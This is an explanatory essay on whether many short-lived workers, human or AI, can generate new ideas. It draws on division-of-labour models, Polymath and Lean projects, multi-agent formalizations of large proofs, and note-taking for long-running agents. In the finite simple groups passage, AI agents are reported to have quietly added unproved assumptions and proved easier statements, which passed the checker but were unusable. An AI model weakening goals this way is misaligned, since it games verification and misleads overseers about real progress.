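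Henrich had earlier given a simple model of the effect of numbers. Suppose everyone in a group of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, by an amount that depends on α, but the results vary by an amount β, and occasionally someone does better. The group's average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if the group size *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, the group needs at least 84 people. If the skill is harder to copy and α is seven times β, it needs more than 600. A group below the threshold gradually loses the skill. A larger group can therefore make up for poor copying, but the size required rises steeply as copying gets worse. This result depends on the assumption that learners can tell who is best.

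Some experiments support the theory. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, asked people to build virtual objects and found that groups made more complex ones than any isolated person could in the same time. Large groups with only partial contact between their members did best. But individual reasoning also played an important part in the inventions.

The historical evidence is more disputed. Henrich used his model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied that the archaeological record doesn't support a general link between population size and complex technology, and that the models rely on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. The theory also describes people who live for decades and differ from one another, unlike the copies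 in HCH.

### Tuning a design and changing it

People can improve a technology a great deal without understanding it. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses Hadza hunters in Tanzania, whose sophisticated bows seem to have developed without anyone fully understanding how they work. But this kind of improvement isn't conceptual insight, since nobody in the wheel experiment had to represent the problem in a new way. The four spokes and the 12 positions for each were given from the start, and the best wheel was one of the 20,736 possible arrangements.

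Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, likewise treats the wheel experiment as an example of optimising a design instead of extending what it can do. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so makers built larger and larger front wheels to carry the rider further with each turn, but this worked only until the bicycle became dangerously unstable. Adjusting the wheel's size could not have produced the chain drive, which removed the limit by letting a small wheel turn faster than the pedals.

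Chance can supply the new element. When capuchin monkeys smash stones, they accidentally make sharp flakes, which could in principle lead to cutting tools. But a monkey would first have to notice that a flake cuts, and the monkeys haven't used the flakes. Reasons can help people notice a useful property like this. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the hypothetical example of archers who believe that hawk feathers suit arrows because hawks fly fast. Once somebody realises that the feathers work because of their twisted shape, the archers can twist turkey feathers, which are easier to get.

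The closest thing to a conceptual insight in the wheel task is realising that spin and balance both matter. In the 2025 experiment, none of the 40 people without a theory had realised this after five attempts. Of the 40 who received the correct theory, 45 per cent reproduced it correctly at the end. The theory was therefore much easier to pass on than to discover, but more than half the recipients lost it in a single handover. If the same share kept it each time, and nobody rediscovered it, the theory would survive four handovers only about 4 per cent of the time.

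## What do mathematical models say about dividing research among many people?

The wheel experiments followed teams of five for less than two hours. To study larger communities over longer periods, philosophers of science build mathematical models in which imaginary scientists follow simple rules. These models give good reasons for splitting a community between rival approaches, even when everyone agrees which approach is better. They also show that sharing every result at once can do harm, though only under fairly narrow conditions. But the modeler supplies the approaches, so the models describe how scientists choose between ideas, not how they come up with them.

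### Why six people should not all use the better method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of rods and balls. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so everyone uses them. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but together they leave a promising method untried. Only guesswork would have succeeded, so they never find the structure.

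Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are six chemists, and that *n* of them using X-rays succeed with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ), while *n* of them using guesswork succeed with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first person on X-rays adds 40 percentage points to that method's chance of success, the second adds 20, and the sixth adds little more than one. That sixth person would give guesswork a 20 per cent chance by trying it alone. If the methods succeed or fail independently and four people use X-rays while two use guesswork, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.3) = 0.825. If all six use X-rays, the chance is 0.7875.

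| Using X-rays | Using guesswork | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 78.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 82.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 80.5% |
| 0 | 6 | 39.4% |

(Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, which makes the algebra simpler.)

The case for dividing the work can be much stronger when people have to choose between theories, as chemists did in the 1780s when they were deciding whether to give up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Suppose the evidence favours one theory by 51 to 49, and that being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth −1. If everyone backs the favourite, the expected value is only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. Now suppose they divide between the theories, and whichever is true has a 50 per cent chance of overcoming its current problems. They then have a 50 per cent chance of settling the matter. Even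 if a later answer is worth only half as much, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Copies of one person with the same evidence would tend to make the chemists' mistake, because they would all prefer the same method. HCH can easily correct this, because a worker who writes the subquestions can tell four copies to try X-rays and two to try guesswork, without having to persuade anyone to work on the less promising method. She must know that both methods exist and roughly how much each gains from extra workers.

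### Competing for a prize

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can have a similar effect in a scientific community, where nobody gives such orders. Suppose each method that works earns a prize, which goes to one of its users at random. If all six chemists use X-rays, each has a 13.1 per cent chance of a prize. Anyone who switches to guesswork has a 20 per cent chance, so somebody switches. A second person would have a 15 per cent chance after switching and has 15.5 per cent by staying, so the split settles at five on X-rays and one on guesswork. That gives the community an 82 per cent chance of success, almost the best available.

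In real science, usually only the first person to make a discovery gets the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by the philosopher Michael Strevens, explains this custom as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. How well it works depends on each method's chance of success. Suppose the six chemists compete for a single prize and, if both methods work, each method is equally likely to succeed first. The lone guesser's chance of winning drops to about 12.3 per cent. Going back to X-rays would give that chemist a 13.1 per cent chance, so everyone ends up on X-rays again. If guesswork had a maximum chance of success of 50 per cent instead of 40, one chemist would still do better by leaving X-rays.

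*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule also discourages scientists from repeating one another's work, since the second person to get a result gets little or no credit. Copies that don't care about credit could be more willing to repeat work, though they might also repeat the same mistakes.

Some methods need a minimum number of people. In Kitcher's formula for such methods, progress is slow at first. If a method needs three people for its full effect, one person achieves 26 per cent of its potential and two achieve 74 per cent. When the number needed is large, a researcher who switches to the method alone achieves almost nothing, so ambition no longer draws people away from the crowded method. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this problem by switching methods and taking the graduate students along.

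### Scientists on a map

Kitcher's chemists have two methods and know how promising each one is. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) instead put their scientists on a map of 10,201 squares. Each square represents one way of studying a topic, with its own question, instruments, method of analysis and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the map is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists start on the flat ground and don't know where the hills are.

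Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everybody else and try to walk uphill. Followers look at the eight squares around them and prefer higher ones that somebody has already visited. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited. Groups of ten controls that found both hilltops took a median of 2,553 rounds. Ten mavericks took 80 rounds on average, and ten followers never found both hilltops in 100 attempts. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the explored share of the hills from 17 to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that mixing the two is a good way to organise research.

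These results came largely from programming mistakes. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined the code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98 per cent of the time. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the program also let them move to one of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would therefore step onto a new square, return to the visited square it had just left, and repeat this forever.

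With the rules corrected, ten controls found both hilltops in every run, taking a median of 93 rounds. Ten mavericks found both in only 75 per cent of runs, taking a median of 109 rounds when they succeeded. Mavericks also no longer prompted followers to explore more. 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the hills on their own and 21 per cent with 50 mavericks present.

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, raised a different objection to the followers, that they spent much of their time repeating work others had finished. Thoma replaced them with "extractors", who work close to the best earlier discoveries without repeating them, and replaced mavericks with "explorers", who move as far as they can from what others have done. The results depended on how far scientists could see and move. When they were limited to neighbouring squares, groups of only explorers did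 best for most of the search. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15 per cent of everything of value on the map, compared with 8 per cent for a group with equal numbers of each type. When scientists could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best, because extractors could notice an explorer's discovery and reach it.

This result is more relevant to HCH than the others because it concerns how much each worker can see. Workers who know only their own branch are like scientists limited to neighbouring squares. They won't hear about a good line of research that someone opens up two branches away, and telling some workers to explore and others to follow up won't help much. But Thoma's scientists also made slower overall progress when they could go anywhere on the map than when they had a range of ten squares, because the extractors rushed to the higher hill and neglected the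 lower one.

Hills are also an easy landscape, because a step that takes one scientist upwards usually helps others nearby. Alexander and colleagues tried a more rugged landscape, in which each scientist accepts or rejects up to 96 statements and the value of accepting one can depend on which others the scientist accepts. Scientists change one belief at a time and keep the change if it helps. In some runs, everyone else also adopts each successful change.

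When the values were random, this copying made almost no difference to how well the scientists did in the end. A change that helps one scientist may harm another who holds different beliefs. When the values followed a regular pattern, copying brought groups to their final level two to five times as fast. Short notes carry the same risk as copying, since advice that was right for its author may be wrong for a reader who has taken a different route. But the scientists in the model copied blindly, and people who tested a change before adopting it would probably do better.

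### When less communication helps

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments, even if every result is accurate. In a medical version of his model, an old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and a new one works 50.1 per cent of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new treatment's rate is 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, and then uses Bayes's rule to revise that opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

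The treatments differ so little that results from 1,000 patients are weak evidence of which is better. A batch of 1,000 patients on the new treatment has about a 46 per cent chance of producing fewer than 500 successes, which would count against it. If all the doctors see all the results, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to abandon the new treatment. Nobody then collects more data on it, so they never discover their mistake. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, misleading results spread slowly. Some doctors keep using the new treatment, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Doctors in a ring take longer to agree but are more likely to settle on the better treatment.

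Zollman has applied this idea to stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most doctors gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory turned out to be largely correct, and Zollman thinks doctors might have found this out sooner if news of the study had spread more slowly.

Small changes to the model's settings can remove the effect. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. At that rate, results from a batch of 1,000 patients are misleading only about one time in 20. The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 per cent, fully connected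 groups reached the right answer 99.1 per cent of the time and rings always did, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected groups took 20. Limiting communication therefore helps when the group is small, the evidence arrives in small amounts and the options are hard to tell apart.

HCH meets some of these conditions but not others. Each short-lived worker gathers little evidence, and research directions can be very hard to compare. But the tree is enormous, so in most cases keeping its branches apart would only slow it down.

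Copies create a worse problem because they start with the same opinion, while Zollman's doctors start with different ones. If each of ten doctors independently has an even chance of preferring either treatment, the chance that they all start out against the new one is 1 in 1,024. Ten copies who share a single random opinion would all start out against it half the time. Less communication wouldn't help then, because none of them would be testing the new treatment.

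A better solution is to tell some workers to keep testing the unpopular option. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend including stubborn or exploratory scientists, and raising standards of evidence, because everyone can then still use all the data. In a related model where scientists tried the apparently worse option 35 per cent of the time, full communication did better than the ring. Los Alamos did something similar when it let Neddermeyer continue with implosion while almost everyone else preferred the gun. This approach does mean that some people spend their time on options that mostly turn out to be worse. Wu and O'Connor (2022) also warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that ways of keeping rival theories under study can delay agreement on a good one.

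### Experiments with groups of people

People don't follow rules as simple as those in the models, and experiments have given mixed results. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes from several experiments that groups sometimes search better when their members see less of one another's work, because they try a wider range of solutions. In one of these, by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), groups with fewer connections seemed to do better on the harder searches.

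In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a search problem. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, although theory predicted that slow communication would help with this kind of problem. One reason the prediction failed was that people adjusted how much they explored according to their network and their potential gains, while the simulated scientists in a typical model follow one rule throughout.

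In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer varied how often people saw each other's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities, and members saw their partners' routes constantly, at intervals or never. Compared with no contact, constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as those with no contact, and their average was close to that of groups in constant contact.

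In the same experiment, letting people reload and adjust their own best earlier route improved average results but reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. Notes that show short-lived workers the best answer so far may have the same effect. To preserve some exploration, some workers could attempt the problem before reading the notes, as long as they can understand it without them.

### What the models leave out

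All of these models start with the options already in place. In Kitcher's problem, each scientist chooses from a given set of rival options. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, likewise describe the usual defence of the priority rule as being about "pre-existing research programs", though they reject that defence. In Zollman's model, doctors choose between two treatments and cannot devise a third.

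Nobody knows at the start where the hills are on Weisberg and Muldoon's map, which seems to leave more room for discovery. But the map's dimensions are fixed, and conceptual insight often means adding one. In the chessboard puzzle, someone who thinks of the colours has added a dimension, rather than found a better place to put a domino. Even if the map were large enough to contain every approach anyone will ever think of, a scientist could reach a revolutionary idea by moving from a neighbouring square, so the model would leave out whatever makes such ideas hard to have.

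The models also make work easy to hand over. A control in Weisberg and Muldoon's model remembers only how valuable its current and previous squares are, and a doctor in Zollman's 2007 model keeps track of one number, the probability that the new treatment is better. A newcomer could take over from either after one short message, so the community would do just as well if every member were replaced after every round. Kitcher's formulas include the number of workers but not how long each one stays. Nothing in these models takes long to understand, so the models can't be used to test the critics' main objection to short lives.

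The model also assumes that every visit to a square on the map reveals its true value within one round, and that research costs nothing. Thoma suggests thinking of a round as about two months of work. On that scale, investigating one square would take about 40 workers who each live for one day, working one after another. The model cannot represent what they would lose at each handover.

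## Where do the ideas come from when a large proof is split into small pieces?

The records of real projects can sometimes show where a new approach comes from, which mathematical models can't. Since 2009, mathematicians have divided several hard proofs among dozens of people in public, on blogs and in shared files, so anyone can look up who suggested what. People with small jobs could check a proof and fill in its details, and some had new ideas along the way, but the central idea and the overall plan usually came from somebody who had studied the whole problem for a long time.

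### A proof with nobody thinking hard

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem together in the comments. He wanted people to post small thoughts, even half-formed ones, instead of polishing an idea in private, and his rules would suit the workers in HCH. Ideally the group would find a solution with "no single individual having to think all that hard".

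Gowers chose a case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem for this experiment, which became known as Polymath1. The case concerns strings of *n* digits, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. Replacing every *x* in a template such as 1*x*3*x* with 1, then 2, then 3 gives 1131, 1232 and 1333, which form a "line", like a row in noughts and crosses. According to the theorem, if you keep any fixed share of all the strings, even 1 per cent, and *n* is large enough, the strings you keep must include a complete line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved this with advanced methods from dynamical systems. Gowers wanted an elementary proof and suggested a way to look for one.

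That October, Gowers and Michael Nielsen reported in *Nature* that 27 people had posted about 800 mathematical comments in 37 days. By then Gowers was fairly sure that they had a proof, and the argument also worked for strings with more than three kinds of digit. The proof didn't follow his original suggestion. The participants showed that if the strings you keep contain no line, they must be noticeably denser inside some smaller structure of the same kind. You can repeat the argument there, but not indefinitely, because the density can't exceed 100 per cent.

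This is good evidence that small contributions can produce ideas, since the group settled on its winning strategy during the discussion. But although the comments were short, Gowers, Terence Tao and a few others who did much of the work followed the discussion for weeks, and they were experts before it began. The comments ran to about 170,000 words, which would take more than 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Mathematics takes far longer to read than ordinary prose, so by the end of the discussion, someone with only one working day could not have caught up.

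### Gaps between primes

In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked on the problem alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved any fixed limit before. Tao then started another public collaboration, Polymath8, to lower the limit.

Zhang's argument uses patterns such as {0, 2, 6}, which you can shift along the number line to get 5, 7, 11 or 11, 13, 17. Some patterns are useless. Every shifted copy of {0, 2, 4}, for example, contains a multiple of 3. Zhang proved that if a usable pattern has at least 3.5 million members, infinitely many of its shifted copies contain two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the pattern is wide.

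The work therefore split into three jobs. One group improved Zhang's estimate of how evenly the primes are spread, another worked out how many members a pattern needed given that estimate, and a third looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. Each group could pass on its result as one or two numbers, so someone could write a program to search for narrow patterns without understanding Zhang's estimate. In about two months they lowered the limit to 4,680, using a pattern of 632 members.

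That November James Maynard, a researcher in Montreal, lowered the limit to 600. He worked alone, and his new way of weighting the candidate numbers didn't need Zhang's estimate. Tao found the same method independently at about the same time. The collaboration then spent several months refining it and lowered the limit to 246.

The group greatly improved both methods, but people working alone had come up with them. This is only weak evidence that groups can't invent methods, because many other mathematicians also worked alone on gaps between primes and found nothing comparable. Tao's case is also ambiguous, since leading the collaboration may have helped him find the new method.

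### How a blueprint divides a proof

The participants in Polymath still had to check one another's mathematics. The proof language Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, does much of this checking automatically. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that people can therefore break up a problem, solve it bit by bit and reassemble the pieces with confidence.

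A team usually starts a large formalization with a blueprint, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the proof. The blueprint lists the definitions and lemmas in ordinary language, shows which ones depend on which, and links each to a precise statement in Lean. If nobody has proved a lemma yet, a placeholder called "sorry" stands in for the proof so that others can still use the lemma.

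The puzzle of the chessboard with two missing corners would have a very short blueprint. We number the rows and columns from 1 to 8, and call a square even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number and odd otherwise.

- Lemma A: of two neighbouring squares, one is even and the other is odd.
- Lemma B: the corners (1, 1) and (8, 8) are both even.
- Lemma C: the full board has 32 even squares and 32 odd ones.
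- Theorem: 31 dominoes can't cover the board without those two corners.

Anyone who can add can prove Lemma B without knowing that the puzzle involves dominoes. Someone else can use all three lemmas to prove the theorem without reading their proofs. A blueprint therefore spares workers most of the catching up, because each needs only a few definitions and statements. But whoever wrote this blueprint had already thought of sorting the squares into two kinds, which was the insight the puzzle required.

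### What Scholze learned about his own proof

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a mathematician in Bonn, challenged Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem concerns "liquid vector spaces", part of their attempt to give the study of real numbers a more algebraic foundation. Scholze had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019 and thought the theorem might be his most important. He still had small doubts and suspected that nobody else had dared to check the details.

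Johan Commelin led the volunteers who took this on, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They prepared a blueprint from Scholze's lecture notes, checked the hardest part in about six months, and finished in July 2022, after 19 months. The proof was correct apart from some minor slips.

In *Half a Year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a blog post from June 2021, Scholze recalled that he had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once. Commelin told him that while formalizing the central part he could see only one or two steps ahead. Lean displayed the current goal, and Commelin proved those steps and then looked at the next ones. So a person can check a very hard argument while seeing only a small part of it at a time, at least if someone else has already written it down.

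Scholze also admitted that when he issued the challenge he hadn't understood why his proof worked. The volunteers needed a result called Gordan's lemma, and to prove it they had to formalize much of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. This made him realise that the heart of his proof was a step from a non-convex problem about real numbers to a convex one about whole numbers. The volunteers' detailed work produced the clue, but Scholze, who had spent years with the problem, recognised what it meant.

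The original proof relied on a complicated construction whose existence was hard to prove. Commelin found that a simpler, explicit one was enough. He was coordinating the project, so he knew what the construction had to achieve elsewhere in the proof.

### Twenty-two million small questions

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 and designed it so that people and programs could work on many tiny problems at once. The project concerns laws that an operation ◇ might obey, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of distinct laws, the participants asked whether the first implies the second, which made 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

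Many of these are easy. Suppose *x* ◇ *y* is the winner when *x* plays *y* at rock, paper, scissors. The order of the players doesn't matter, so the operation obeys the law above. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. The law above therefore doesn't imply the associative law, which would make these equal. A program can find such an example by trying all 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables for three objects. Each answer may also settle others, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

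In less than three weeks, fewer than a thousand questions were left. Some of these had no finite counterexample, so participants had to invent ways to build infinite ones. In a "greedy" construction, they filled in an infinite table one entry at a time, using rules that guaranteed they would never get stuck or break the law. For other cases, they adapted a technique from group theory to build larger examples from smaller ones by attaching an extra coordinate to each object. They had proved every answer in Lean by April 2025. Their paper reports several new ways to construct operations that obey particular laws.

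These ideas came up while people were working on individual pieces. Nobody needed to know the answers to plan the project, because a program can list the laws, though Tao still had to decide that the questions were worth asking. The project was also unusually easy to divide this way, since someone could work on one implication without understanding the other 22 million.

### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

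In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from simple ones, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the simple ones, with a proof that none is missing. About 100 mathematicians wrote that proof over several decades, and Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats it as a collaboration across generations and countries. Daniel Gorenstein, one of the mathematicians who worked on the proof, proposed a 16-step plan for it in 1972.

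Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to formalize all 15,000 or so pages in 24 days. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, says that formalizing a single theorem from the classification once took 15 people six years.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents the blueprint that Axiom gave to the agents. The blueprint follows the original human proof. According to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, the plan had 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, with roughly 40 pages of published mathematics per task. The agents divided the tasks much further. The finished code has 2.05 million definitions and statements, averaging about 21 lines each.

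机器之心 describes two serious problems caused by dividing the work. Early on, agents often added an unproved assumption to a statement and then proved the easier version. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid, but the project couldn't use them, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the project completed only one of its planned results. The remaining tasks were too large for anyone to tell how much progress the new code represented. Axiom made the tasks smaller and required agents to explain how their partial results would combine into the intended result. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who built another system for long formalizations, list similar problems, including statements that drift from their intended meaning and local repairs that damage distant parts of the proof.

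The agents also found an error in a published 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results used to show that the list is complete. The proof assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always leads back to the same family, but the agents found a counterexample. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true despite the flaw in this proof.

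To repair it, Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the four mathematicians who, as Scientific American recounts, wrote a 350-page overview of the classification. A theory Solomon published in 1976 supplied the key idea for a new route, and the agents then constructed and proved a new theorem that made the route work. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem.

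So workers with small tasks found the error and proved something new, but the idea that guided the repair came from someone who had known the subject for fifty years. The shorter route shows that a piece of a proof can be new and correct but unnecessary. An agent assigned to fill one gap has little reason to ask whether the proof could avoid it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, with and without a director

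Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. A reviewer's question exposed a gap. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that Wiles spent a year trying to fix it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, and was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had abandoned would work. A newcomer with good notes could have read about that approach, but would still have had to see that it now solved a different problem.

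In August 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models took 11 days to produce the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that other mathematicians published in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only one line of Lean during the run, which stated the theorem. The agents wrote the other statements, 29,511 theorems in all, averaging about 440 lines of code each. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sometimes told them which major result to work on next.

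The agents therefore did most of the detailed planning, though they had a published route to follow. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me links every statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which statements still need a proof.

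Agents sometimes found connections between pieces. On the tenth day, one agent took just over two hours to finish a step expected to take weeks, mainly because it noticed that a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard part. Another agent expected a statement to be fairly difficult to prove until a reviewing agent suggested deriving it from two lemmas the team had already proved. Reviewers also caught false statements, one of them less than two hours before the end.

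But much knowledge was not shared between files. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Vaniver's example of HCH, in which separate branches prove the same lemma, would lead us to expect this waste. In the model's own assessment, the result is not readable as mathematics. The Liquid Tensor Experiment gave Scholze a better understanding of his proof, whereas the Fermat run mainly established that a proof people already understood was correct. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalize the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

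Anthropic later repeated the project without a directing researcher or Prove2Me. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that shared a database and finished in 28.7 hours. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first one. No agent worked for much more than a day, which is close to the lifespan Christiano often has in mind for HCH. The experiment also shows that a team can manage without a person directing it. The agents did start with a plan, though. They had a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. They also received 47 lemmas from the earlier run.

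### Where the whole problem had to fit in one head

The projects differ in how much of the thinking somebody had done before the work was divided.

| Project | Source of the central idea | Typical piece | Longest stay | New at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Experts, during the discussion | A blog comment | 37 days | An elementary proof |
| Polymath8 | Zhang, then Maynard and Tao | A better estimate or pattern | Over a year | Much smaller limits |
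| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Scholze and Clausen | A lemma | 19 months | A simpler ingredient and a reason why the proof works |
| Equational Theories Project | Participants, for the hard cases | One implication | About seven months | New constructions |
| Finite simple groups | About 100 mathematicians | About 21 lines of code | 24 days | A counterexample and a theorem |
| Fermat, first run | Wiles, Taylor and their predecessors | One theorem | 11 days | A complete formal proof |

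Three of the six projects formalized known proofs. Their central ideas came from earlier mathematicians, so these projects can't show whether short-lived workers could have found them. They do support Christiano's claim that people who each hold a small part of a theory can use it and check it together. Wei Dai worried that some skills work only on a whole problem. Verifying a proof like Wiles's is evidently not one of those skills, though inventing one may still be.

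The other three projects began with open questions, and the size of the question mattered. A participant who solved a hard case in the Equational Theories Project could see the entire case at once, even if they knew little about the rest. Polymath1 had no piece that could be understood this way until people who had read the whole discussion worked out a strategy. Maynard's method replaced one of the parts into which Polymath8 had divided its work. Someone working only to improve that part would have had little reason to look for a proof that didn't need it.

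## Can written notes carry understanding from one AI session to the next?

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could consult a list of the statements that still needed a proof. Most research has no such list, so anyone who takes over has to rely on notes in ordinary prose. AI agents depend on such notes whenever a job involves more text than a model can take in at once. In controlled tests, notes have sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes not at all, and they seem most useful when they direct the reader to the original results.

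### When the context window fills up

A language-model agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly. Each call gives the model the session so far, including its instructions, the files it has read and the output of its commands. The model then writes the next step. The model's weights don't change while the agent works, so anything the agent learns exists only as text. Developers measure this text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word.

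When the text gets too long, developers usually have the model summarise it, which they call compaction. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes how a coding agent called Pi does this. The model summarises the older part of the conversation, and the summary replaces it. Pi keeps its original instructions and about 20,000 tokens of the most recent messages. *LOCA-bench* (2026) covers other ways to save space, such as deleting old material by fixed rules or letting the model store information in files and read it back later.

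Files can outlast a session, so a fresh session can read what an earlier one left. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that five agents treated every task as new and five kept something between sessions. Gemini CLI, one of the second group, adds notes to a file that the program loads into the instructions of later sessions. A session that starts with such notes is much like a new copy of Hugh who has been handed a notebook. Compaction has a similar effect in the middle of a job, since afterwards the model has only a summary of the earlier work.

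### A plan, a log and a reference program

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) explains how to use these tools on a project lasting several days. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Such programs already existed. This one also had to calculate how its predictions change when its inputs change slightly, which makes it much quicker to fit to data.

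A file called CLAUDE.md contained the plan, which the agent kept in view and could edit. A second file, CHANGELOG.md, served as lab notes. The guide recommends recording the current status, finished tasks, accuracy at key points, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. Without a record of what failed and why, later sessions will repeat the same failed approaches. A new session could start with an instruction to read the log and pick up the next task.

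The agent also needed a way to measure its progress. It kept testing its work against CLASS, an established solver, aiming to agree to within 0.1 per cent. Models sometimes stop before finishing a long job, so the guide suggests a "Ralph loop", a simple program that sends the agent back to check whether it is done.

Mishra-Sharma thought building the Boltzmann solver might suit one agent working in sequence, with helpers when needed, better than a large team. Many agents working in parallel had built a C compiler over about 2,000 sessions. But each stage of a Boltzmann solver feeds the next, so a small error in an early stage shifts everything after it, and somebody has to trace it through the whole chain to find it. Comparing results with CLASS could narrow down where the error was. The players in Ought's relay had no such help, despite all the notes in their shared document.

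Within a few days, the agent's solver matched CLASS to within 1 per cent across its various outputs. People had needed months or years to write solvers with only some of CLASS's features. But the agent's solver wasn't accurate enough in every regime, and the agent spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. For a while it tested only one set of inputs. Its notes let it continue the work but didn't make it an expert, and people already understood the theory behind what it was rebuilding.

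### Thirty-one explorations in an hour

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had been working on an unsolved problem for several weeks when his friend Filip Stappers gave it to Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes what happened.

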